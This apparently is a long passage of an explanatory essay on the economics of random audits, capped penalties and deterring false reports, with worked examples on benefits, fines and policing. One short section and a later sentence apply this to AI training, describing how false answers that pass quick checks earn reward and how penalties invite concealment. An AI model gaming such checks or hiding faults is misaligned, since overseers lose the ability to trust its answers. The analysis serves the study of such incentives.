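# Random audits, limited penalties and the deterrence of false reports

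## Reports, audits and the condition for honesty

In a random audit, an inspector checks a report picked by lot, and whoever made the report faces a penalty if it turns out to be false. Tax authorities, benefit offices, environmental regulators and arms-control inspectorates use random audits because they receive more reports than they can verify. The economic theory of random audits deals with how often the inspector has to check, how heavy the penalty has to be, and how far a heavier penalty can make up for fewer checks. It draws on the economics of crime, which Gary Becker formalized in 1968, and on the study of "costly verification", which Robert Townsend began in 1979 with a model of contracts in which one party can learn the other's private information only by paying for it.

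Government benefits are a simple example of the problem, because eligibility often depends on facts that only the applicant knows. Applicants for transit benefits in Washington, D.C., often overstate what they spend on commuting, and they fraudulently claimed at least $17 million in 2006, according to figures cited in *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2024). *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of the US Supplemental Security Income program, which pays monthly cash only to people who, among other requirements, have less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can audit only a fraction of the people who say they meet this limit.

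### The benefit claim

Suppose that a benefit office pays 100 to anyone who declares assets below a limit. The claimant knows whether the declaration is true. The office, which we will call the inspector, does not know, but can find out through an audit that costs c. Economists usually call the claimant the agent and the inspector the principal. Assume for now that audits are always accurate and cost an honest claimant nothing.

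Three more quantities are enough to describe the claimant's choice. The gain g, here 100, is what a claimant wins from an undetected false report. The audit rate p is the probability that the inspector audits a given report. The penalty S is everything a caught liar loses compared with an uncaught one, so it includes giving back the gain.

An ineligible claimant who tells the truth gets nothing. One who lies keeps g with probability 1 − p, and with probability p ends up with g − S. On average the lie therefore brings

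(1 − p)g + p(g − S) = g − pS.

Lying does not pay if this is zero or less, which gives the honesty condition:

**pS ≥ g.**

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. The condition leaves out eligible claimants, who have no reason to lie, and the audit cost c, which matters only to the inspector.

If the office takes back the 100 from a caught liar and adds a fine of 300, the total penalty is 400 and the required audit rate is 100/400, or 25%. At that rate, a liar has a 75% chance of keeping 100 and a 25% chance of losing 300, so the average gain is zero. A liar would gain 20 on average at an audit rate of 20% and lose 20 at 30%. If the office could only recover the money, S would equal g and the condition would hold only at an audit rate of 100%, because a caught liar would lose nothing beyond the gain.

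Formulas for the minimum audit rate differ because writers define the penalty differently. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, leaves repayment out of the fine F and so arrives at a minimum rate of g/(F + g), which is again 25% when F is 300. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, write that a person offends if g exceeds p times the fine. They have in mind gains that the offender keeps even when caught, such as a meal taken from a cabin in the wilderness. The offender then loses only the fine, so with a fine of 300 the required rate rises to a third.

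Actual penalties vary considerably relative to the gain. Das and colleagues mention that Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus an administrative fee of up to $100. On a $5 toll, the full fee makes S equal to $105, so catching just under 5% of evaders would be enough to deter evasion. Das and colleagues also cite Chinese fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover for unlicensed exports. If the whole turnover counts as gain, the required rate is between 10% and 20%.

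At an audit rate of exactly 25%, the claimant in the benefit example is indifferent between lying and honesty. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent claimants do whatever is worst for the inspector. One of their examples has the same proportions as the benefit claim, with an extra payment of 1 and a penalty of 4. Under their assumption, the inspector in that example still faces lies at 25%. At any higher rate everyone is honest, but the inspector could always do slightly better with a rate a little closer to 25%. So there is no best rate, though rates just above 25% come as close to the best as one likes.

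Jaag avoids this problem by fixing a safety margin in advance. If lying has to be worse than honesty by at least 20, the audit rate in the benefit example becomes (100 + 20)/400, or 30%. The margin also protects against underestimating the gain. If a lie were worth 115 to some claimant, that claimant would still lose money on average by lying at the 30% rate.

These calculations assume the claimant cares only about averages. Many people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. Polinsky and Shavell point out that such people are easier to deter, because only lying is a gamble under random audits. For instance, a claimant might have savings of 400 and satisfaction that rises with the square root of wealth, so that each further unit of money adds less satisfaction. An audit rate of about 19% is enough to keep this person honest, compared with 25%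 for someone indifferent to risk.

### Why the check has to be random

Random checking saves money. Suppose 1,000 people might apply to the office, 400 of them are over the asset limit, and an audit costs 40. That is cheap by the standards of real programs, where, as Jalota and colleagues note, an audit often costs about as much as the benefit itself. With no audits, all 400 ineligible people claim, and the office loses 40,000. If the office audits every claim, the ineligible people stay away, and it pays 24,000 to audit the 600 eligible people. Auditing a random quarter of claims also keeps the ineligible people away, and costs 6,000.

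But the 25% has to be the audit probability as the claimant sees it. Suppose the office still audits a quarter of claims but announces that it will audit only people whose surnames fall in the first quarter of the alphabet. The audits still cost 6,000. For 100 of the ineligible people the audit rate is now 100%, four times the rate needed to deter a false claim, and for the other 300 it is zero. Those 300 claim, and the office loses 30,000.

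There is an exception when the inspector has too little money to reach the threshold. If the office can afford to audit only one claim in ten, the expected penalty is 40 against a gain of 100, so auditing everyone at the same rate deters nobody. Concentrating the same number of audits on an announced 40% of surnames raises the rate within that group to 25%, and its members become honest. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004) makes this argument about traffic police. When police are few, it is better to tell drivers where they are, since at least nobody will speed on those roads. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, keeping their locations secret makes drivers obey the limit everywhere. Even within the announced group, the inspector still chooses whom to audit at random.

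Timing can also make checks predictable. Inspectors of US nursing homes typically arrive unannounced but on a fairly regular cycle. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival followed the same pattern. They estimate that making the visits unpredictable would increase effort as much as conducting 10% more inspections would.

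A fixed quota of checks creates a similar weakness, because people can keep track of how many checks remain. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods while the other side watches; one application is the diversion of nuclear material. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one inspection. Suppose, as in the benefit claim, that a single violation is worth 100 if it succeeds and brings a fine of 300 if it fails. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should then inspect in the first period with probability 20%. If the inspection comes in the first period, a violator who has waited can safely violate in the second and gain 100. If it doesn't, it is certain to come in the second period, and a violator who has waited can gain nothing.

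Waiting to see what happens is therefore worth 20 on average, the same as violating at once. The inspector cannot push this figure any lower with a single inspection if the other side can see when it has been used. An independent 25% chance of inspection in each period would remove the profit altogether, because the first draw carries no information about the second. This would take only half an inspection on average, but the inspector must be able to pay for two if both draws come up.

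### Commitment and truthful rules

In the benefit example, the 25% rate deters false claims, so all 150 audits fall on people who told the truth. An office that looked only at the next audit would skip it rather than spend 40 to confirm what it already believed. The rate therefore requires commitment, which is the inspector's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rule and then carry it out regardless. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, write that the most important use of commitment in their own model is to make the inspector pay for checks even though none will ever find a liar. Jaag notes that the g/(F + g) formula also requires commitment, because it fails if claimants doubt that the audits will happen.

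A rule is incentive compatible if no claimant does better by lying than by telling the truth, given that the inspector will follow the rule. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972. For the benefit office, a rule of auditing a quarter of claims, recovering the payment from liars and fining them 300 is incentive compatible, but auditing only a fifth of claims with the same penalties is not.

Much of the theory considers only rules under which everyone is honest, although real inspectors tolerate some lying. The revelation principle justifies leaving out the other rules. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award, Allan Gibbard first formulated the principle in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others then extended it. For any rule, including one under which some people lie, one can work out what each kind of claimant would report. One can then write a new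 rule under which claimants state the truth and receive whatever their old report would have brought them. Nobody wanted to switch reports before, so nobody gains by lying now, and the results are the same.

For example, suppose an office audits nobody and pays 100 to everyone who claims to be eligible. A truthful rule with the same result would pay 100 to everyone, including those who admit that they are over the limit. This makes it plain that the lax rule also pays ineligible people. Limiting the search to truthful rules therefore doesn't exclude a better result.

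Audits complicate the principle because the inspector must use the report alone to decide whether to audit, but can treat an audited claimant according to both the report and the truth the audit reveals. Erlanson and Kleiner deal with this in their proof, and the principle still holds. Nobody is ever penalized under a truthful rule, so the inspector can set the penalty as high as any cap allows without affecting honest people.

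The principle guarantees that honesty is one stable outcome of the new rule, but there may be others. Das and colleagues therefore judge an audit policy by the worst outcome it permits. The principle also assumes that the inspector can commit to the rule.

### Scores in place of money

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, a method of training computer models by scoring their answers. A program or a second model gives each answer a numerical reward, and a training update then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward takes the place of money. A false answer that passes a quick check earns extra reward, and an occasional thorough check can take reward away. A benefit claimant compares g with pS before deciding whether to file a false claim. In training, the update replaces that decision, making false answers more common if they have scored better on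 average than honest ones and rarer if they have scored worse.

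## Becker's case for rare checks and large penalties

Honesty depends only on the product of the audit rate and the penalty, so an inspector can secure it with many audits and a small penalty, or with few audits and a large one. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974), Gary Becker argued that few audits and a large penalty are cheaper. He asked how many offenses a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished, and he judged the answers by the total loss from crime: the harm offenders do, less what they gain, plus the cost of catching, convicting and punishing them. Economists have since used the same framework for tax evasion and pollution, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI systems.

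### Fewer audits, larger penalties

Detection uses up labor and equipment. Becker cites public spending of more than $3 billion on American police and courts in 1965, and an average of about $500 for each reported case of seven major felonies. A fine uses up very little, because the treasury gains what the offender loses. *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Garoupa 2000) treats it as a costless transfer. If offenders care only about their average loss, the inspector can therefore raise the penalty and cut the audit rate in the same proportion, which reduces spending on audits without changing anyone's behavior.

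Suppose that filing a false report brings a gain of 100 and an audit costs 20. With a penalty of 200, the inspector has to audit half of all reports to deter false ones, which costs 10 per report. Raising the penalty to 10,000 cuts the share that must be audited to one in a hundred and the cost to 0.20 per report.

| Penalty | Audit rate needed | Expected penalty | Audit cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
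| 100 | 100% | 100 | 20.00 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.20 |

The required audit rate is g/S, so audits cost cg/S per report, or 2,000/S in this example. Each doubling of the penalty halves this cost, but most of the saving comes from the first increases. Raising the penalty from 200 to 1,000 saves 8 per report. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 saves only another 1.80, and further increases can save at most the remaining 0.20. An inspector with reason to avoid extreme penalties can therefore set a much lower one and still get most of Becker's saving.

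Becker wrote that if offenders were indifferent to risk, society would minimize its loss by "lowering p [the probability of conviction] arbitrarily close to zero" and raising the fine to match. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, quote this passage alongside Kolm's 1973 paraphrase, "hang offenders with probability zero".

Without a ceiling on the penalty, there is no best policy, because raising the penalty further always lowers the cost a little. To avoid this problem, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) assume a cap, which they attribute to limited liability or statute, in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. Their model covers firms, such as lenders, that score applicants and verify some of their claims. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Becker did not formally consider a cap. Two papers published in 1979, one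 of them by Polinsky and Shavell, pointed out that when there is a cap, Becker's argument implies setting the fine at that cap.

### The maximal fine

Garoupa gives a short proof. Its setting is broader than false reports and includes harmful acts that are worth committing. For example, a factory might discharge waste when hauling it away would cost more than the damage it does. Each person can commit an act that brings them a gain g and does harm h to others. Gains vary across people with density z(g), and the government knows only this distribution. It chooses a penalty S, which cannot exceed a cap M, and a detection rate p, which costs x(p) to maintain. Offenders keep the gain even when caught, so the fine S is their whole penalty.

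People offend if their gain is at least pS. Social welfare is the sum of offenders' gains, less the harm they do and the cost of enforcement:

**W = ∫ (g − h) z(g) dg − x(p), integrated over all gains g from pS upward.**

The best penalty is the cap, M. Suppose it were lower. The government could then adjust it freely, and would set it so that the expected penalty pS equaled the harm h and only people who gain more than h would offend. If the government then lowered p slightly, it would save money on detection, and society would lose almost nothing because the few extra offenders would gain almost as much as the harm they did. The original combination of p and S therefore could not have been the best.

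The same reasoning shows that the best policy tolerates some offenses that do more harm than good. With the penalty at the cap, the best detection rate satisfies

M(h − pM) z(pM) = x′(p).

The right-hand side is the cost of slightly more detection and is positive, so pM must be less than h.

Suppose gains from offending are spread evenly between 0 and 200, each offense does 100 of harm, the penalty is capped at 200, and each check costs 20. If the government checks half the population, the expected penalty equals the harm, and welfare is 15 per person. If it checks only 40%, the expected penalty falls to 80, and the tenth of the population with gains between 80 and 100 starts to offend. Averaged over the whole population, their offenses reduce welfare by 1 per person, but the government saves 2 per person on checks, so welfare rises to 16.

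This tolerance depends on counting offenders' gains as part of social welfare. Stigler, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted in 1974), asked what evidence there is that society places any positive value on the satisfaction a murderer or arsonist gets from the crime. In the numerical example, leaving the gains out would raise the best detection rate from 40% to 100%, since each additional check would prevent harm of 100 and cost only 20. The case for the maximal fine holds however society values these gains, because raising the fine to offset fewer checks saves money without changing behavior. Auditing theorists mostly avoid the question by looking for the cheapest rule that makes everyone honest.

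Actual fines are far from maximal. Polinsky and Shavell note that most American parking fines were below $50, and that the usual penalty for underpaying income tax was about 20% of the shortfall. The tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995, so a dollar of underpaid tax cost the taxpayer about two cents on average. They conclude that governments could easily double many fines and spend much less on enforcement without losing deterrence. But governments may avoid maximal fines for good reasons that Becker's argument omits, and much of the later literature is about what those reasons might be.

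The case for rare checks and large penalties can hold even when the penalty is not a transfer. A prison term harms the prisoner and costs the state money, with no offsetting gain to anyone. Polinsky and Shavell show that the longest sentence is still best if prisoners mind each year equally. A 10% chance of one year and a 1% chance of ten years lead to the same number of years served on average, and the second requires much less detection. The result can fail if the early years are the worst, because of stigma or because people discount the distant future. Ten years are then less than ten times as bad as one, so achieving the same deterrence with the longer sentence requires more prison time overall.

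### Lying about the ability to pay

When fines are capped at a person's wealth, the largest possible fine depends on a fact that the offender knows better than the government does. An offender can claim to be unable to pay, and this claim is itself a report that someone may have to audit. Polinsky, in *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe*, derives that the best fine for lying about one's wealth equals the fine for the offense divided by the audit rate.

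Someone who admits to having the money pays the fine for the offense, while someone who falsely pleads poverty pays nothing unless audited, and then pays the fine for lying instead of the original fine. The gain from lying is therefore the original fine, so the formula is the honesty condition pS = g with g equal to that fine. If the fine for the offense is 300 and the authority audits a quarter of all pleas of poverty, the fine for lying should be 1,200.

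That penalty may be more than the person can pay. Someone with savings of 800 can afford 300 but not 1,200. If they plead poverty, they face at most a 25% chance of losing 800, or 200 on average, which is better than paying 300 for certain. Polinsky and Shavell report that whenever the best audit rate is below 100%, some people who could pay lie about their wealth. The best audit rate is always positive, rises as audits become cheaper, and reaches 100% if they are cheap enough. The fine for the original offense should also be somewhat lower than it would be if wealth were visible, because a smaller fine reduces the gain from pleading poverty.

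### Who bears the risk

When offenders are risk-averse, an inspector who raises the penalty can cut the audit rate more than proportionally without weakening deterrence. This seems to strengthen Becker's case, but Polinsky and Shavell proved in 1979 that the best fine may be below the maximum when offenders are risk-averse and their well-being counts.

The earlier claimant, who has savings of 400 and whose satisfaction is the square root of wealth, illustrates why. A fine of 144 would reduce this person's satisfaction from 20 to 16, so a 50% chance of the fine reduces it by 2 on average. A fine of 400 would reduce it from 20 to 0, so a 10% chance also reduces it by 2 on average. The two policies deter equally well and leave an offender equally badly off, but the treasury collects an average of 72 per offender under the first and only 40 under the second. The difference of 32 is the cost of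 the extra risk under the second policy.

If a check costs 20, the harsher policy saves 8 for each person subject to checks and loses 32 for each person who offends, so it is worse overall if more than a quarter of the population offends.

This loss arises only when somebody pays a fine. If a rule makes every claimant honest and audits never err, nobody pays one, and risk aversion lets the inspector audit less. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion about laws that punish only people who fall short of a standard of conduct. People meet the standard to avoid the fine, so nobody bears any risk and the maximal fine is best. Risk aversion is therefore a strong objection to huge parking fines, because many people will go on offending, but a weak objection to huge penalties that prevent false reports.

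Becker made an exception for offenders who enjoy risk, because a rare, large penalty deters them less than a frequent, small one with the same average. He noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the sentence.

Averages may also be a poor guide to how people judge small chances. Dhami and al-Nowaihi point out that decades of experiments contradict expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk and the basis for nearly all of this literature. They show that Becker's conclusion also holds under two alternative theories. In rank-dependent utility, people distort probabilities when they weigh outcomes. In cumulative prospect theory, they also judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

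Rare checks with large penalties could still fail if people did not notice very small chances of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell consider people who cannot distinguish between chances below 1% and treat them all as 1%. Raising the audit rate from 0.5% to 1% would not deter these people any further. People who rounded the same chances down to zero would lie at either rate, whatever the penalty.

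### Small lies and large ones

Stigler objected that if minor offenses already carry the maximum penalty, worse offenses can't be punished more severely. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, Stigler wrote, "he had just as well take $5,000." Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offense marginal deterrence, and it requires the expected penalty to rise with the size of the offense.

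False reports also differ in how much the claimant gains from them. Suppose the gain is 50, 100 or 500, depending on how much the claimant hides, and penalties are capped at 10,000. An audit rate of 1% deters the two smaller lies but leaves an average profit of 400 on the largest. To deter all three, the inspector has to audit 5% of reports. At that rate, a penalty of 1,000 is enough for a lie worth 50 and 2,000 is enough for a lie worth 100, so only the largest lie needs the full 10,000.

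Polinsky and Shavell show more generally that when one detection rate covers offenses of many sizes, the worst offenses determine the rate, and the penalties for the others can be well below the maximum.

The inspector could still impose 10,000 for every lie. Claimants who are honest under the graded scale would stay honest, but a claimant desperate enough to lie for 50 under any penalty could hide enough to gain 500 and face the same penalty. Under the graded scale, the extra 450 would add 450 to the expected penalty.

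Polinsky and Shavell warn that a scale of penalties steep enough to separate large offenses from small ones may leave the penalties for small ones too low to deter them. In their analysis, the penalty for the worst offense is still the cap.

A single combination of audit rate and penalty may not suit everyone. *Punishment Menus* examines a scheme in which people choose a combination in advance. Those with little inclination to break the rules choose rare audits and high penalties, while those with a strong inclination choose frequent audits and low penalties. In the paper's model, this choice both reduces audit costs and improves deterrence.

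### Courts, officials and concealment

Becker's exchange of fewer checks for larger penalties works only if raising the penalty does not itself make a liar less likely to be punished. People other than the inspector can affect that likelihood. According to Polinsky and Shavell, James Andreoni argued in 1991 that high sanctions may make juries less willing to convict.

Suppose the chance of conviction after a successful audit falls steadily as the penalty rises, from 100% for a trivial penalty to zero for one of 10,000. A penalty of 9,000 then leads to conviction in one case out of ten, so it deters no better than a penalty of 1,000, which leads to conviction in nine out of ten. The most effective penalty is 5,000, at which courts convict half the time and the inspector needs to audit 4% of reports. The falling chance of conviction therefore limits how severe the penalty should be, but the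 best policy in the example still combines rare audits with a penalty fifty times the gain.

Corrupt officials also weaken large penalties. An inspector who discovers a lie that carries a penalty of 10,000 can offer to ignore it for 5,000, which leaves both parties better off. If every case ended this way, the expected penalty would be half the intended amount. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, bribery stops only if the inspector's own expected penalty for it is at least as large as the penalty for the original offense. If the authorities caught one corrupt inspector in five, they would need to fine each one they caught 50,000 to protect a penalty of 10,000.

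Claimants themselves can lower the chance of detection by spending money on concealment. Arun Malik argued in 1990, again as reported by Polinsky and Shavell, that higher sanctions may lead people to put more effort into avoiding detection. Concealment is worthwhile for a claimant when the fine it avoids exceeds its cost, so a larger fine makes concealment more attractive. Hochberg (2026) derives the general form of this condition, for penalties in AI training, in *Fixed or just hidden?*

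How much this weakens Becker's case depends on what concealment does. Suppose a claimant can spend 30 to halve the chance of being audited and caught. This cuts the expected penalty from 100 to 50, whether the penalty is 200 or 10,000. Lying and hiding it then brings an average profit of 20, and to remove that profit the inspector has to raise the expected penalty for an unhidden lie to 140. That means auditing 70% of reports with the smaller penalty and 1.4% with the larger, so enforcement still costs much less with the larger penalty.

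Suppose instead that spending the same 30 on concealment lowers the chance of detection by half a percentage point. This saves the claimant 1 in expected penalties if the penalty is 200, which is not worth buying, but 50 if the penalty is 10,000. The large penalty therefore does create a demand for concealment, but the inspector can remove the profit by raising the audit rate from 1% to 1.2%.

Concealment weakens deterrence more when it is complete. If a liar can spend 30 to rule out detection, a lie earns 70 whatever the penalty. Where some people lie regardless, the money they spend on concealment is wasted, and a larger penalty can lead them to spend more.

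### Mistaken audits

Audits can also be wrong. Let a be the false-alarm rate, the chance that an audit finds an honest person guilty, and let b be the miss rate, the chance that it clears a liar. Assume everyone must file a report and the inspector audits a share p of them.

An honest person now loses paS on average. A liar gains g and loses p(1 − b)S on average. Honesty is at least as good as lying if

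−paS ≥ g − p(1 − b)S,

which rearranges to

**p(1 − a − b)S ≥ g.**

Polinsky and Shavell obtain the same factor for crimes in general. Misses weaken deterrence by making lying safer. False alarms also weaken it, because honest people who may be punished anyway have less to lose by lying. Stigler had already noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime for this reason. Officials who frame honest people to extort money have the same effect. If the two error rates, a and b, add up to 100%, an honest person is as likely to fail an audit as a liar, and no penalty can deter lying.

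If only some reports are open to audit, the condition becomes p(1 − b)S ≥ g. A person who is ineligible for a benefit and does not apply for it will not be audited, so false alarms add no risk to being honest. False alarms instead affect eligible claimants, some of whom may stop claiming benefits they are entitled to.

Making the penalty larger and audits proportionally rarer leaves an honest person's average loss unchanged, though many people's first objection to Becker is that a huge penalty will sooner or later hit someone innocent. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 15%, the expected penalty pS has to be 125 instead of 100 to deter a lie worth 100. If the inspector audits 62.5% of reports with a penalty of 200, an honest person has one chance in 32 of losing 200, an average loss of 6.25. If the inspector audits 1.25% of reports with a penalty of 10,000, an honest person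 has one chance in 1,600 of losing 10,000, and the average loss is again 6.25.

The equality holds generally because an honest person loses a times pS on average, which is the same whenever pS is the same. A larger penalty then falls on proportionally fewer innocent people. Errors require a higher expected penalty, but they are not by themselves a reason to prefer small fines. Polinsky and Shavell find that the best fine is still the maximum one even when errors occur.

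When checks can wrongly flag honest people, risk aversion favors smaller fines. Honest people then bear risk as well as offenders, so it is no longer enough for the rule to deter every lie. Most people would rather face one chance in 32 of losing 200 than one chance in 1,600 of losing 10,000, even though the expected loss is the same.

In the earlier example of a person with savings of 400, replacing a 50% chance of a fine of 144 with a 10% chance of a fine of 400 cost the public 32 in lost revenue per offender. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same change costs 5% of that, or 1.60, per honest person. If everyone is honest and an audit costs 20, the harsher policy is still better because it saves 8 per person in audit costs. If an audit costs less than 4, the milder policy is better. Polinsky and Shavell stress that honest people usually far outnumber violators, so the wish to spare honest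 people risk can substantially reduce the best fine.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar result by counting the harm of a false accusation directly. If that harm grows faster than the penalty, rare and severe penalties hurt honest people more in total than frequent and mild ones. For example, if the harm grows with the square of the penalty, a wrongful penalty of 10,000 does 2,500 times as much harm as one of 200. It happens one-fiftieth as often, so the total harm is 50 times as large. A social planner who counts this harm prefers more detection and milder penalties, while a firm that pays for the audits but does not bear the harm prefers severe penalties and little detection.

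## How often to audit when the penalty is capped

Few inspectors could impose a penalty of a hundred times the gain. Nobody can pay more than they have, and Garoupa interprets the cap in Becker's argument as the offender's entire wealth. The law often sets a lower limit. Many American states restrict fines for breaking environmental rules, for example to $5,000 a day (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*). A contractor who expects to earn 250 from future work with an agency may also walk away rather than pay a fine of 1,000, so the agency can threaten a loss of at most 250 unless it can collect in some other way. In a contest, the winner may have nothing to lose but the prize, and some training algorithms limit how much a single bad score can count against a model's answer.

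### The lowest rate that deters

Write M for the cap. The honesty condition is pS ≥ g, and the inspector needs the fewest audits when S is as large as possible. Setting S equal to M gives the lowest audit rate that deters a lie:

**p = g/M.**

The audit rate needed to deter false reports rises faster as the cap falls toward the gain. For a gain of 100, lowering the cap from 400 to 300 adds about 8 percentage points to the rate, but lowering it from 200 to 100 adds 50.

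If M is less than g, the formula gives a rate above 100%, so no amount of auditing deters a false claim. This can happen when a claimant has already spent the money. Someone who received 100 and has only 60 left loses at most 60, and comes out 40 ahead even if an audit is certain. The office can avoid this by auditing before it pays, because a liar who is caught then loses the payment, plus whatever fine the office can collect.

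When audits can be mistaken, the penalty cap must be higher to deter lying. With the error rates in the earlier example, deterring a lie worth 100 requires a cap of at least 125, even if the inspector audits every report.

### Why a higher cap can call for more audits

When the cap rises, an inspector determined to deter every lie can always audit less, but one who weighs the cost of audits against the harm they prevent may audit more. In Garoupa's example, a fine limited to one penny would deter almost nobody, so the government should spend almost nothing on catching people. If the limit rose to a meaningful sum, catching people would become worthwhile.

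The earlier numerical example shows both effects. Gains from an offense are spread evenly between 0 and 200, each offense does 100 of harm, offenders keep their gains, and each check costs 20. Garoupa's formula for the best detection rate becomes

M(100 − pM)/200 = 20, or p = 100/M − 4,000/M².

| Cap | Best audit rate | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 0% | 0 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 50 |
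| 200 | 40% | 80 |
| 400 | 22.5% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 96 |

When the cap is below 40, an audit costs more than the harm it prevents. As the cap rises from 40 to 80, each audit deters more people, so the government should audit more often. Above 80, most of the harmful offenses are already deterred, and the government should use the larger fine to save on audits, though the expected penalty keeps rising.

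The turning point depends on how quickly large gains become rare. Garoupa measures this with ε = −g z′(g)/z(g), where g is the gain and z is its density. The best audit rate rises with the cap as long as the expected penalty is below h(1 − ε)/(2 − ε), where h is the harm. If gains are spread evenly, ε is zero and the turning point is half the harm, the 50 in the table. If ε is 1 or more, a higher cap always lowers the best audit rate.

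When the penalty is capped at a person's wealth and the government knows that wealth before auditing, it should audit people with moderate wealth most often. The poorest can pay too little to make audits worthwhile, and a low audit rate is enough to deter the richest. If the government learns a person's wealth only after catching them, it has to audit everyone at the same rate, which is too high for the poorest and the richest.

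*Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) finds another reason why penalties and checks may rise together. In its model, firms can stay out of a regulated activity altogether, and regulators reward a good record of compliance. Under those conditions, the largest possible penalty may not be the best one.

### Spending a fixed number of audits

The audit budget is often fixed as well as the penalty. Take again the benefit office that can afford to audit only one claim in ten, with a gain of 100 and a cap of 400, and suppose that all its 1,000 claimants would lie if lying paid. The office deters nobody if it spreads its 100 audits evenly over all of them, but it keeps 400 claimants honest if it announces that group and draws every audit from it. In general, each audit can keep M/g people honest, or four here.

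Concentrating audits on an announced group reduces lying here, but it doesn't save the office any money. If the office spreads its audits evenly, it pays out 100,000 on false claims and takes 400 from each of the 100 liars it audits, so it loses 60,000. If it concentrates them, it loses 100 to each of the 600 people outside the group, which is also 60,000.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, worked out when it is worthwhile to concentrate checks on one group if people differ in how much they gain from offending. In their opening example, 50 people in a town of 100 always obey the law, and the other 50 offend unless they are sure of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they check at random, the crime rate is 50%. If they announce that they will check all 50 brown-eyed citizens and nobody else, only the crime-prone half of the blue-eyed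 citizens offend, and the rate falls to 25%. Eye color is unrelated to crime in this example, but targeting by it works because citizens know their own eye color and can't change it. If people could move freely out of the targeted group, concentrating checks would fail.

Whether concentration helps depends on how the share of people who lie changes with the audit rate. If two groups are audited at different rates, the overall share who lie is on the straight line between two points of the curve relating lying to the audit rate. Concentration therefore helps if the curve is above such a line at the rate the office could afford for everyone. When all claimants gain 100, everyone lies until the audit rate reaches 25%, and then no one does, so concentration helps at any budget too small to deter everyone.

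If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 200, the curve is a straight line. With a cap of 400 and 100 audits, 800 of the 1,000 claimants lie whether the office audits each claimant with a probability of 10%, or audits each member of a group of 200 with a probability of 50% and no one else.

Concentrating audits on fewer claimants can also increase lying. Suppose 600 claimants would each gain 40 from a lie and can be deterred by an audit rate of 10%, while another 400 would each gain 200 and can be deterred only by a rate of 50%. The office can't tell the two groups apart. Auditing everyone at 10% deters the 600 and leaves 400 liars. Moving all the audits to an announced group of 200 claimants, at a rate of 50%, deters those 200 but leaves the other 800 free to lie.

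With 200 audits, the best plan for these claimants is to use two audit rates. Auditing everyone at 20% leaves 400 liars, because that rate is higher than needed to deter small lies and too low to deter large ones. Auditing 250 people at 50% and the other 750 at 10% also takes 200 audits but leaves 300 liars. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that an inspector almost never needs more than two groups. They also show that when the budget grows, the inspector should enlarge the high-rate group and leave both rates unchanged.

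This result differs from the advice in Lazear (2006), *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, which develops the argument about announcing where the police are. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated when people find the desired action hard, so students who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test will cover. Eeckhout and colleagues object that Lazear considers only schemes in which the rest of the material is never tested, and that a zero chance of testing it is usually too low. In the example with 200 audits, an office that never audited outside the announced group would have at least 400 liars.

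Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders use announced groups of this kind. They announce which stretch of highway they will watch and during which six-hour period, and also run some unannounced checks. Eeckhout and colleagues studied police records from 2000 to 2003. On the two main highways, drivers on an announced stretch had a 20% to 25% chance of being checked, compared with 1% or 2% at other times. After adjusting for traffic and dates, the researchers estimate that the announcements reduced the number of speeders by between 5% and 16%, a small response to a more than tenfold increase in the chance of being caught.

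When the yearly number of tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, the police announced checks about five times as often and kept the rates roughly the same, as the theory predicts. But the records cover drivers' behavior at only two audit rates, so we can't tell from them whether the curve between those rates has the shape that makes concentrating checks worthwhile.

The Belgian police have a further reason to concentrate their checks. Their budget limits how many tickets they can process, while checking a law-abiding driver costs almost nothing. Drivers speed less on announced stretches, and the police rarely check elsewhere, so concentrated checks produce fewer tickets than the same number spread evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues show that concentration can be worthwhile under a limit on tickets even where it would not be under a limit on audits.

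In *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety*, Bauernschuster and Rekers (2019) found that large one-day speed checks, publicized in advance, reduced accidents and casualties by 8%. The publicity also warned drivers about the dangers of speeding, so fear of a fine may not explain the whole effect.

### Audits that depend on past conduct

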